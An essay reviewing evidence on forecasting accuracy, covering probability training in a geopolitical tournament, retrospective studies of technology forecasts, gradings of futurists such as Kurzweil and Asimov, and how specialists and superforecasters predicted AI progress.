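*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of three groups. One group had no training, one learned the principles of probability, and one had "scenario training", which taught people to imagine more possible futures and keep their probabilities consistent. Each course took about 45 minutes.

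Chang and colleagues report results for people who worked alone over all four years. The tournament used the doubled Brier scale, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Year and course | Average Brier score, untrained | Average Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2, combined course | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
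| Year 3, with political principles | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4, with political principles | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

People took the course at the start of a season, and in each year the trained group was still more accurate at the end, eight to ten months later. They can't have memorised the answers, because the questions were about events that had not happened yet.

The table covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and in every year but the second, the trained groups had fewer of these people than the untrained group. In the first year, the untrained group had 152 and the two trained groups had 119 and 113, although random assignment should have made the groups about equal in size. If training drove away less committed people, the table would overstate the benefit of training. But Mellers and colleagues also found a clear benefit when they analysed nearly all the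 first-year forecasters, so dropouts probably don't explain the benefit. In that larger sample, probability training also worked better than scenario training.

Training improved both calibration and discrimination, so it did more than make people cautious. After the first year, people who scored high and low on reasoning tests gained about equally from the course. But everyone in the project had a degree, so the experiments don't show how much people without one would gain.

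It is less certain which principles helped, because the researchers did not test them separately. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when forecasters reported using comparison classes and less accurate when they reported reviewing past errors. Chang and colleagues think the second result arose because people usually review their errors after a bad forecast. If so, it is no reason to skip the review, and such correlations are weak evidence about causes. Of the four political principles, considering other people's perspectives was associated with less accurate forecasts, and the other three had no significant association with accuracy.

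Starting from base rates can also make forecasts worse when something unusual happens. One question in 2011 asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual frequency over four months, and lowered this as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, so the answer was yes. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 (lower is better), about the same as a constant forecast of 15%, while untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. One bad score does not discredit the method, but the arrival of a transformative technology may be a similar exception.

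### Practice and teamwork

Teamwork helped more than training. In the second year, untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.39 in the middle weeks of a question, where lower is better. Trained people working alone averaged 0.36, untrained people in teams 0.32, and trained people in teams 0.28. Team members shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and they received some extra instruction in how to do so. The project assigned people to teams at random, so this comparison is experimental too. The superforecasters scored 0.19, but the project had chosen them for their earlier accuracy, so their lead doesn't measure how much elite teams add.

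A year of scored forecasting had no clear benefit by itself. In the second year, returning forecasters who had seen their own scores for a whole season but had never had probability training scored 0.39 on average, the same as untrained newcomers. This is evidence against the idea that keeping score would be enough to improve futurists' forecasts, although a tournament with about a hundred questions a year may offer too little repetition.

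Chang and colleagues also measured "targeted practice", the average number of forecasts a person made on each question. People who did more of it were more accurate in most years. In the first and third years, but not the second and fourth, part of the benefit of training seemed to come from this habit, because trained people revised their forecasts more often. People chose how often to revise, so those who revised more may have been more accurate because they were more interested in the questions. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for how often and how late people forecast.

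### Does calibration training carry over?

In calibration training, which is narrower than the project's course, people answer many questions, state how sure they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone whose "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time learns to say 70% instead. Chang and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that just telling people about biases is the cheapest remedy and the least effective. Several studies found that feedback improved calibration and discrimination, sometimes after a short session. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned a calibration game to train its own staff.

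Such training carries over to another subject only if the person is overconfident to a similar degree there. Suppose a futurist learns from a hard quiz to say 70% whenever she feels 90% sure. On questions about next year's computer chips, she might be right 85% of the time when she feels 90% sure. Saying 90% would give her a calibration error of (0.90 − 0.85)² = 0.0025, but saying 70% would give her (0.70 − 0.85)² = 0.0225, nine times as much. Since people's calibration depends on how hard the questions are, anyone who trains on trivia and then forecasts technology runs a real risk of overcorrecting in this way.

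The tournament provides some evidence that training helps with new subjects. A general lesson about probability improved forecasts on topics from wars to currencies, and the questions changed every year. There is much less evidence about longer horizons, since questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Even within that time, when people said they were certain, they were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. A futurist trained on short-term questions could therefore remain too sure about 2050. Neither experiment tested forecasts that far ahead.

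### Trends and expert opinion in old technology forecasts

To study longer horizons without waiting decades, researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened. In 2012 Carie Mullins, an engineer at a consultancy then called the Tauri Group, completed such a study for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies, governments and others. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team managed to check 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, and short-term forecasts did better than medium- and long-term ones.

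*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-authored, comes from the same line of work. It compared forecasts on nine attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon were significantly related to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, but forecasts gathered from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues take this to mean that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen at all. Experts may also have made safer predictions, since each forecaster chose what to forecast.

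The forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This doesn't fit the stereotype that futurists always expect things too soon, but most of these documents probably weren't by famous futurists.

Open Philanthropy then funded a study limited to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth*, a RAND study and two NASA reports. The forecasts covered economics, population, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Of 761 assessable forecasts, Mullins's team could check 435 and analysed 423. Trend analysis, whether numerical or descriptive, was more accurate than expert opinion, and every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate.

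In this study, forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year ones. Part of the reason may be how Mullins judged success. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, she counted it as right if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be three years out and still count as right, while a thirty-year forecast could be nine years out. The rule is reasonable for comparing methods over the same forecast period, but equal success rates over different periods do not show that the predicted dates were equally accurate.

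Neither of Mullins's studies was an experiment, and the documents differed in much more than method. Forecasters can extend a numerical trend only in subjects where someone has collected the numbers, and those subjects may be easier to predict by any method. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 likely innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He attributes their higher success rate to steady trends in cost and performance already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data could not explain why.

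The 423 forecasts in the 2018 sample also came from only 16 documents, an average of about 26 each. Forecasts in one document share authors and assumptions, so a single careful or lucky report could account for much of a method's lead. The comparison of energy cost forecasts by Meng, Way and colleagues is stronger on this point because models and specialists forecast the same six technologies. In that comparison too, extending past trends worked better than asking specialists, at least up to 2019.

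A forecast based on a trend depends on accurate data and good reasons to expect the trend to continue. Luu blames many of Kurzweil's misses on extending growth that was slower than Kurzweil claimed or that soon stopped. People can also pay too little attention to trends. Epoch AI guesses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test partly because some of them did not extrapolate earlier results.

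Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn from the study it had paid for. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts seldom state how confident the forecaster was, and that there is usually no simple baseline to compare them with. Open Philanthropy also found the "random guess" comparisons in the studies by Fye and Mullins unconvincing. Kott and Perconti's 2018 study of military technology forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead has many of the same problems. Without stated probabilities, none of these studies can show whether overprecise forecasters did worse, or whether training would have helped them.

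### Do numbers only imitate rigour?

A sceptic could accept all the tournament results and still object to probabilities for things like molecular nanotechnology, which have no base rate. A futurist who gives molecular assemblers a 23% chance of existing by 2050 may be making a guess look like a measurement. Choosing a comparison class still involves guesswork. The base rate for Iraq's weapons could be 4% or 17% depending on which countries and weapons the analyst counted, and the choice could matter far more for assemblers, since the facts about other countries' weapons were at least fairly well known.

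The objection is right about false precision. If the best possible estimate is 20%, saying 23% worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.23 − 0.20)² = 0.0009. No realistic number of forecasts would show whether the extra digit meant anything, yet readers may take it as a sign of careful analysis.

But leaving out the number only makes the ignorance harder to see. According to Chang and colleagues, policymakers took the intelligence agencies' "highly probable" to mean 100%. Stated probabilities can also be scored, which is usually impossible with vague words. *Futurism's Track Record* makes a similar case for building quantitative models even if one does not believe the results, because critics can then attack and correct individual parts.

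Scoring forecasts is a weak safeguard against bad ones when the first result is decades away. As a partial remedy, New Space Economy suggests that a forecast about 2040 should name measurable signs to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036. A futurist who expects assemblers by 2050 could likewise give probabilities for particular laboratory results over the next five years. Readers would have a reason to discount the 2050 forecast if these short-term forecasts went badly. Accurate short-term forecasts would show that the futurist understands the research, but not that he can tell how long the remaining steps will take.

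## How accurate were well-known futurists, and were the trained ones better?

Graders have put the hit rates of well-known futurists anywhere from 3% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from how the graders scored predictions and which ones they chose. Futurists with scientific training did not do noticeably better than the rest. People who knew an industry from the inside seem to have done better, but there is little evidence for this.

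### Luu's grading of eight futurists

Dan Luu's 2022 essay is the harshest of these gradings. He wanted to learn which ways of predicting work, and he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he wouldn't be picking them himself. He dropped people with little to grade, such as Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were mostly too far ahead to check, which left eight. The list selects for fame, but Luu didn't choose people by their results.

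He graded predictions as written. If a prediction joined several claims with "and", all of them had to be true. He graded near misses as wrong. A statement that something "may" happen didn't count, because nothing could prove it false. But he was generous about reasoning, and gave futurists credit for events that happened for reasons quite different from the ones they gave.

Only three of the eight made enough clear predictions for a percentage:

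- Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. Luu used Wikipedia's list of his predictions, for dates from 1985 to 2019.
- Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster, scored 3% on roughly the first half of his book *Visions* (1997).
- Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998).

These differences are too small to rank the three men. If Kurzweil's 59 predictions were a random sample of everything he predicted, four hits would be consistent with a true hit rate of about 3% to 16%.

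Alvin Toffler's predictions, like John Naisbitt's, were mostly too vague to score. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions whose dates had passed, and Luu found none that were right. O'Neill, a physicist, wrote in the early 1980s that satellites would be beaming power to Earth by 2000 and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

Some predictions failed even though the trend behind them was real. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, so he should have realized that people would not need the extra lines.

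### The people Luu added

Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors.

Steve Yegge, a programmer with inside knowledge of Amazon and Google, published a set of predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. Grading for the general direction instead of the exact wording would have given him seven or eight. With only nine predictions, though, someone with a true hit rate of 25% or 75% could plausibly get the same score. Yegge's forecasts were also shorter-range than many of the futurists', although Luu says even the futurists' short-range predictions scored far below 50%.

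The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won 23 out of 23 public bets. He mostly bets against people who expect something drastic, so his record is close to what always predicting "no change" would have scored. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. His record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but betting against drastic change doesn't identify which big changes are coming.

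Luu's third case is a set of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, made public through the lawsuit against the company. Bill Gates and his colleague Nathan Myhrvold foresaw, for example, that the web browser would become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system. Luu did not score the memos because they give few dates, but he judged them about as accurate overall as Yegge's predictions and much more ambitious.

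Choosing people for their remembered successes is the same mistake as listing famous failures, and Luu acknowledges the bias. He replies that Yegge kept making good predictions after Luu first noticed him, often for the right reasons. This partly answers the objection for Yegge, but it doesn't help with the Microsoft memos, which Luu could only read once the outcome was known. Microsoft was also large enough to help bring about some of what its leaders predicted.

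### Luu's explanation

Luu thinks the futurists did poorly mainly because they were too certain, applied one or two big ideas to everything, had only shallow knowledge of most subjects they wrote about, and did not examine their past errors.

Computer speed illustrates the first three. Many of the futurists assumed that computers would keep improving at the old exponential rate or faster. According to Luu, by about 2000 so many engineers expected trouble keeping up that rate that undergraduate courses taught the problem. A well-informed forecast would have put a lot of probability on a sharp slowdown and some on ways of avoiding it. Kurzweil instead relied on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress keeps speeding up, and wrote that people could chart this acceleration "with remarkable precision" in information technologies.

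Kaku did expect the usual way of making chips to reach its limits. But he based his forecasts on quantum physics, so he predicted that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020, while fibre-optic cables, which he considered a quantum technology, would survive.

A futurist can be right without understanding the subject. Dixon correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but his reason was that programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new processors. Luu points out that hardly any bugs arise that way.

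The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom Luu adds as an example of a pessimist, shows the fourth habit. At the start of his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that it was too late to prevent a large rise in the death rate. When this did not happen, he changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s", and he still maintains that the book was fundamentally right. Yegge, by contrast, thought readers had graded his predictions too generously, and Microsoft's leaders criticised themselves for failing to see why earlier products would flop.

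This account fits Tetlock's finding that experts with one big idea ("hedgehogs") forecast worse than those who draw on many ("foxes"). Luu says he wrote nearly all of the essay before reading other people's evaluations of forecasters, so the agreement is some evidence for his account. But he named the causes after he knew who had failed, and the eight futurists tended to have several of the habits at once, so we can't tell from their records which habits made their forecasts worse.

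Studying past forecasts or knowing an industry well did not always prevent bad predictions. O'Neill spent longer than any of the others on why earlier futurists had been wrong. He decided that they had underestimated spaceflight, so he made more optimistic forecasts about it, which were badly wrong. Steve Ballmer knew his industry deeply and had information as good as Gates's, but he wrongly said that there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share.

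Luu makes a similar complaint about modern AI forecasts by people who have practised calibration and state probabilities. Open Philanthropy staff wrote a long report that modelled when AI might transform the economy. By Luu's account, the model's probability that this happens by 2100 is 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 and 88% if computing power is free and unlimited. Someone without deep expertise in hardware chose the assumption that determines where the estimate falls in that range. Luu thinks training in probability can't make up for missing knowledge of the subject. The complaint is reasonable, but the forecast runs to the end of the century, so nobody can score it yet.

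### A kinder verdict on three science-fiction writers

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reached a much milder conclusion. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, was answering sceptics who think long-range prediction is hopeless. He commissioned Arb Research, the firm of Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, sometimes called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only predictions from their non-fiction. The three became famous for their stories, so their fame shouldn't depend much on whether those predictions came true.

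Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and hired people to help score hundreds of predictions. The table covers only the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb's hit rates leave out any prediction that graders found ambiguous or a near miss. The next column gives the hit rates with all of those counted as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate if ambiguous ones count as wrong | Hit rate on "difficult" predictions |
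|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke's correct predictions seemed less surprising, and several of Heinlein's were trivial, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. One of Heinlein's predictions about the common cold had to be correct, because he predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure and that they would have conquered it.

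These scores are much higher than Luu's, and treating near misses as wrong explains only part of the gap, as the table shows and Luu accepts. He also objects that Arb counted as correct some statements he would not have graded, such as that computers "may well" help people be creative or that pollution would become more apparent. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled in a typical time horizon for each author, which gave these writers less chance than Kurzweil to be wrong about timing.

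The difficulty ratings may also be biased by hindsight. Surprisingly, Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on their predictions as a whole, possibly because of Arb's five-point difficulty scale. Arb meant the scale to measure how far a prediction departed from conventional wisdom, but its top grade was "prescient", a word people normally use only for predictions that came true. Graders who knew the outcome could easily have rated the successes as harder.

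Karnofsky admits that there is no clear standard for "fine", and that he judged by reading the predictions and considering how hard they looked. The verdict also suited his larger argument that people should take forecasts of advanced AI seriously. But he usefully points out that past futurists may have been badly overconfident and still have made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A forecaster who gets 45% of his bold predictions right is worth reading, as long as readers don't treat each one as a certainty. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to rate how confident the three writers were, so their scores can't show whether greater confidence went with more errors.

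### How Kurzweil can score 7% and 86%

Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) have been graded more often than any other futurist's. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers quote the combined share of the first two groups, 86%. He had earlier divided the same material into 108 predictions and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct.

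In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong of *The Seer-Sucker Theory*) reported how volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided the text into 172 statements, and nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. He told graders to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*). A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, graded nearly all of the same statements.

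Another 34 volunteers later graded 105 of the book's statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about realistic virtual presence or touch, and graded all five false.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Share judged right |
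|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 count | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | 171 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | 7% |

One of Kurzweil's predictions shows how grading rules can affect the result. He predicted that by 2009, computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings and pins, through credit cards, to thin books. He marked this "essentially correct", citing book-sized computers, a music player not much larger than a credit card and a computer worn on the wrist, but no ring-sized computer. Luu graded Wikipedia's shorter version, in which people use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and marked it wrong because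 only the book-sized computers had come true.

On Armstrong's scale, a grader who thought two of the four sizes existed could reasonably have rated the prediction "weakly true" or "weakly false". Arb might have called it a near miss and left it out of the hit rate.

Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 10 are plainly right, 30 are plainly wrong and 60 are partly right. A grader who counts the partly right predictions as successes reports a hit rate of 70%. A grader who counts only the plainly right ones reports 10%. A grader who leaves out the partly right ones reports 10 out of 40, or 25%.

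Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen 2009 predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be roughly right accepted only one or two of the same ten.

A forecaster's accuracy score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. This gives the passage a score of 50%, but it would score zero if graded as a single prediction.

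But the 7% and 86% scores cover different sets of predictions, so the gap isn't only due to how strictly they were graded. All 147 predictions in Kurzweil's set were for 2009, while many of the 59 in Luu's were for 2019, and the volunteers judged the 2019 predictions much less accurate.

Kurzweil argues that his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so being a few years late still supports his view of the future. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. If one passed in 2033, he argues, he would lose the bet but his view would still be "essentially correct". That defence is fair for readers who only want to know roughly where technology is heading, but it doesn't help an investor who needs a product to sell in 2029.

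Luu also thinks the volunteers' results make the predictions look too accurate. In the 2019 grading, 12% of the individual verdicts were "true", but that doesn't mean 12% of the predictions were true. If each prediction gets the average of its verdicts, only 3 out of 105 round to "true". Luu is right about what the 12% means, but his alternative is severe. If seven out of ten graders call a statement "true" (1 point) and three call it "weakly false" (4 points), the average is 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging moves predictions towards the middle from both ends, so it also makes fewer of them plainly false: 32 out of 105 (30%), compared with 52% of the individual verdicts.

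The volunteers' 30% to 42% is probably the most useful estimate for the 2009 predictions, because it doesn't rely on Kurzweil's own assessment or on that of a single critic. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reached a similar view. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody had calculated a baseline, and when readers asked how he knew, he said it was a subjective impression.

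The gap between Kurzweil's own 86% and the volunteers' figures looks like overestimation. Other futurists also rate their own predictions highly. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a forecaster who reviewed his predictions from the 1990s judged 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most online readers gave him zero. These futurists scored themselves after the event, so their scores don't show how sure they were when they made the predictions.

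### Kahn and Wiener stated their confidence

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener are an exception, because they came close to stating a probability in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They listed 100 innovations, which Albright reviewed, as very likely by the end of the century, and wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Albright had eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds grade the list. Each expert separately gave every forecast one of five marks, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was at least as good as "Okay", the second-best. About 45% met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's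 homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90% to 95% of the list would come true, they were extremely overprecise. Giving every item a probability of 92.5% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.47, compared with 0.25 for giving every item 50%. Nearly half of the 0.47 would be calibration error: (0.925 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.23.

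Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, for example that 90% to 95% of the items each had a good chance of happening. Muehlhauser considers this but finds the stronger reading more likely, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so the items on the main list should all be above 83%. Even if they had meant only 65% for each item on the main list, their Brier score would have been 0.29, worse than if they had given every item 50%.

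This is the clearest evidence of overprecision in any of these records, though it comes from one book by two people. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts could still have been informative. Grading the 25 less likely innovations would help test this, because a much lower hit rate on those would mean that they could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones, even though their probabilities were too high.

### Were the trained futurists better?

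The next table compares these forecasters. Much of the education column is empty because the graders were not studying education. In *Prediction*, an MIT Alumni Association article, Marcott lists Kurzweil in the class of 1970. Kaku and O'Neill were physicists, and Gates left university without finishing. Luu made the judgments about subject knowledge. A dash means the grader did not assess or record the trait.

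| Forecaster | Credential | Knowledge of the subjects predicted | Certainty expressed | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | MIT, class of 1970 | Founded a speech-recognition company; shallow on chips | High | 7%; 30–42% for 2009; 24% for 2019 | Luu; volunteers |
| Kaku | Physicist | Shallow on many subjects | High | 3% | Luu |
| O'Neill | Physicist | Shallow | — | 0% of a few predictions | Luu |
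| Dixon | — | Shallow where Luu could check | — | 10% | Luu |
| Yegge | — | Deep | Low; he called his predictions random | 50% | Luu |
| Caplan | Economist | — | Stated odds, mostly even | 100% of 23 bets | Caplan |
| Gates and colleagues | Gates had no degree | Deep | — | Very good, but unscored | Luu |
| Asimov | — | — | — | 44% | Arb |
| Clarke | — | — | — | 47% | Arb |
| Heinlein | — | — | — | 32% | Arb |
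| Kahn and Wiener | — | — | 90–95% | About 45% | Albright's panel |

There is no sign here that a credential helps. The two physicists have the lowest scores, while Gates, who had no degree, helped write some of the most perceptive predictions. Kaku scored 3% even though he interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years. He argued in *Visions* that physicists are especially good at predicting the broad outlines of the future and that most popular forecasts come from people who only use technology.

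But Kaku's physics degree is not a credential in computing or biotechnology, which he wrote about at length. O'Neill's predictions about spaceflight were closer to his training, and they failed too. He is only one case, though, and spaceflight depends heavily on budgets and politics, which are not part of a physics education.

People who know a subject well do appear to make better predictions about it, as Luu argues. Kurzweil's record allows a rough comparison across fields without differences in temperament, since the forecaster is the same. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had done much better on software, the field he knew best, than on hardware or biology. But people who know a technology well can still be too optimistic about their own projects. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and predicted that one would exist by 1985, which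 Luu judges to have been decades too early.

The comparison is also unfair to people who made bolder predictions. Caplan bet mostly on things staying as they were, Yegge looked five to ten years ahead in his own industry, and O'Neill predicted cities in space. Luu replies that boldness doesn't excuse Kurzweil, because the few predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be safe ones, such as there being no global economic collapse. That is a good reason not to give Kurzweil extra credit for boldness, but we still don't know how Yegge would have done on Kurzweil's questions.

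The link between knowledge and accuracy depends almost entirely on people Luu chose because he remembered them as accurate. Without Yegge and Microsoft's leaders, nobody in the table is rated "deep", leaving no well-informed forecasters to compare with the others. Luu also rated each person's understanding of the subject after he knew how the predictions had turned out, and it is easy to see deep understanding in a memo that proved right.

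## Who forecast AI progress better: specialists, skilled generalists or the public?

In a tournament that scored them on the same questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The specialists came closer, but they also expected more progress in climate technologies than the superforecasters did, and those technologies fell short of expectations. The specialists' better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism as well as knowledge.

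### The claim that AI experts predict no better than anyone else

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is much cited for its finding that experts' predictions about AI look just like everybody else's. The paper analysed 257 predictions, dating from the 1950s onwards, that had been collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

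Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones. In 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%), AI was 16 to 25 years away. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive.

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how people had made their predictions, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated one of these, "expert authority," as a list of experts. In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, the same numbers as in the paper.

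An AI researcher who explained his reasoning could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on AI, was among the non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups.

AI Impacts did not have time to sort all the predictions again. It pointed instead to an edited version of the data with four groups, including researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group looked:

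| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups look different, and the futurists are closer to the AGI researchers than to the other outsiders. Critics who attribute the futurists' early dates to ignorance of the field have to explain why some specialists gave similar dates.

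Neither version of the comparison shows who was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived. Only the 15 predictions whose dates had passed could be checked, and all were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found it ominous that these failed predictions had placed human-level AI about as many years away as the rest had. But a prediction made in 1985 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 27 years away. Most long-range predictions were too recent to have failed, so part of the resemblance is automatic.

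Specialists may also differ from other people before they learn anything about the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts. It roughly estimates that drawing forecasters from this group makes the median predicted date for human-level AI about two decades earlier, and that the tendency to publish mainly short-term predictions makes it earlier by less than another decade. The argument about who becomes an expert applies to any technology, because people seldom spend their careers on something they expect to fail.

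### What the 2022 tournament found

Better evidence comes from forecasts that researchers could score. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams, 89 of them were superforecasters. The other 80 were domain experts from several fields, so far fewer than 80 were AI specialists.

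Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
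| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave each result at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, but neither group did well. If we score the four results as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' probabilities get an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, where lower is better. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The olympiad result surprised both groups most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano also made forecasts about the olympiad.

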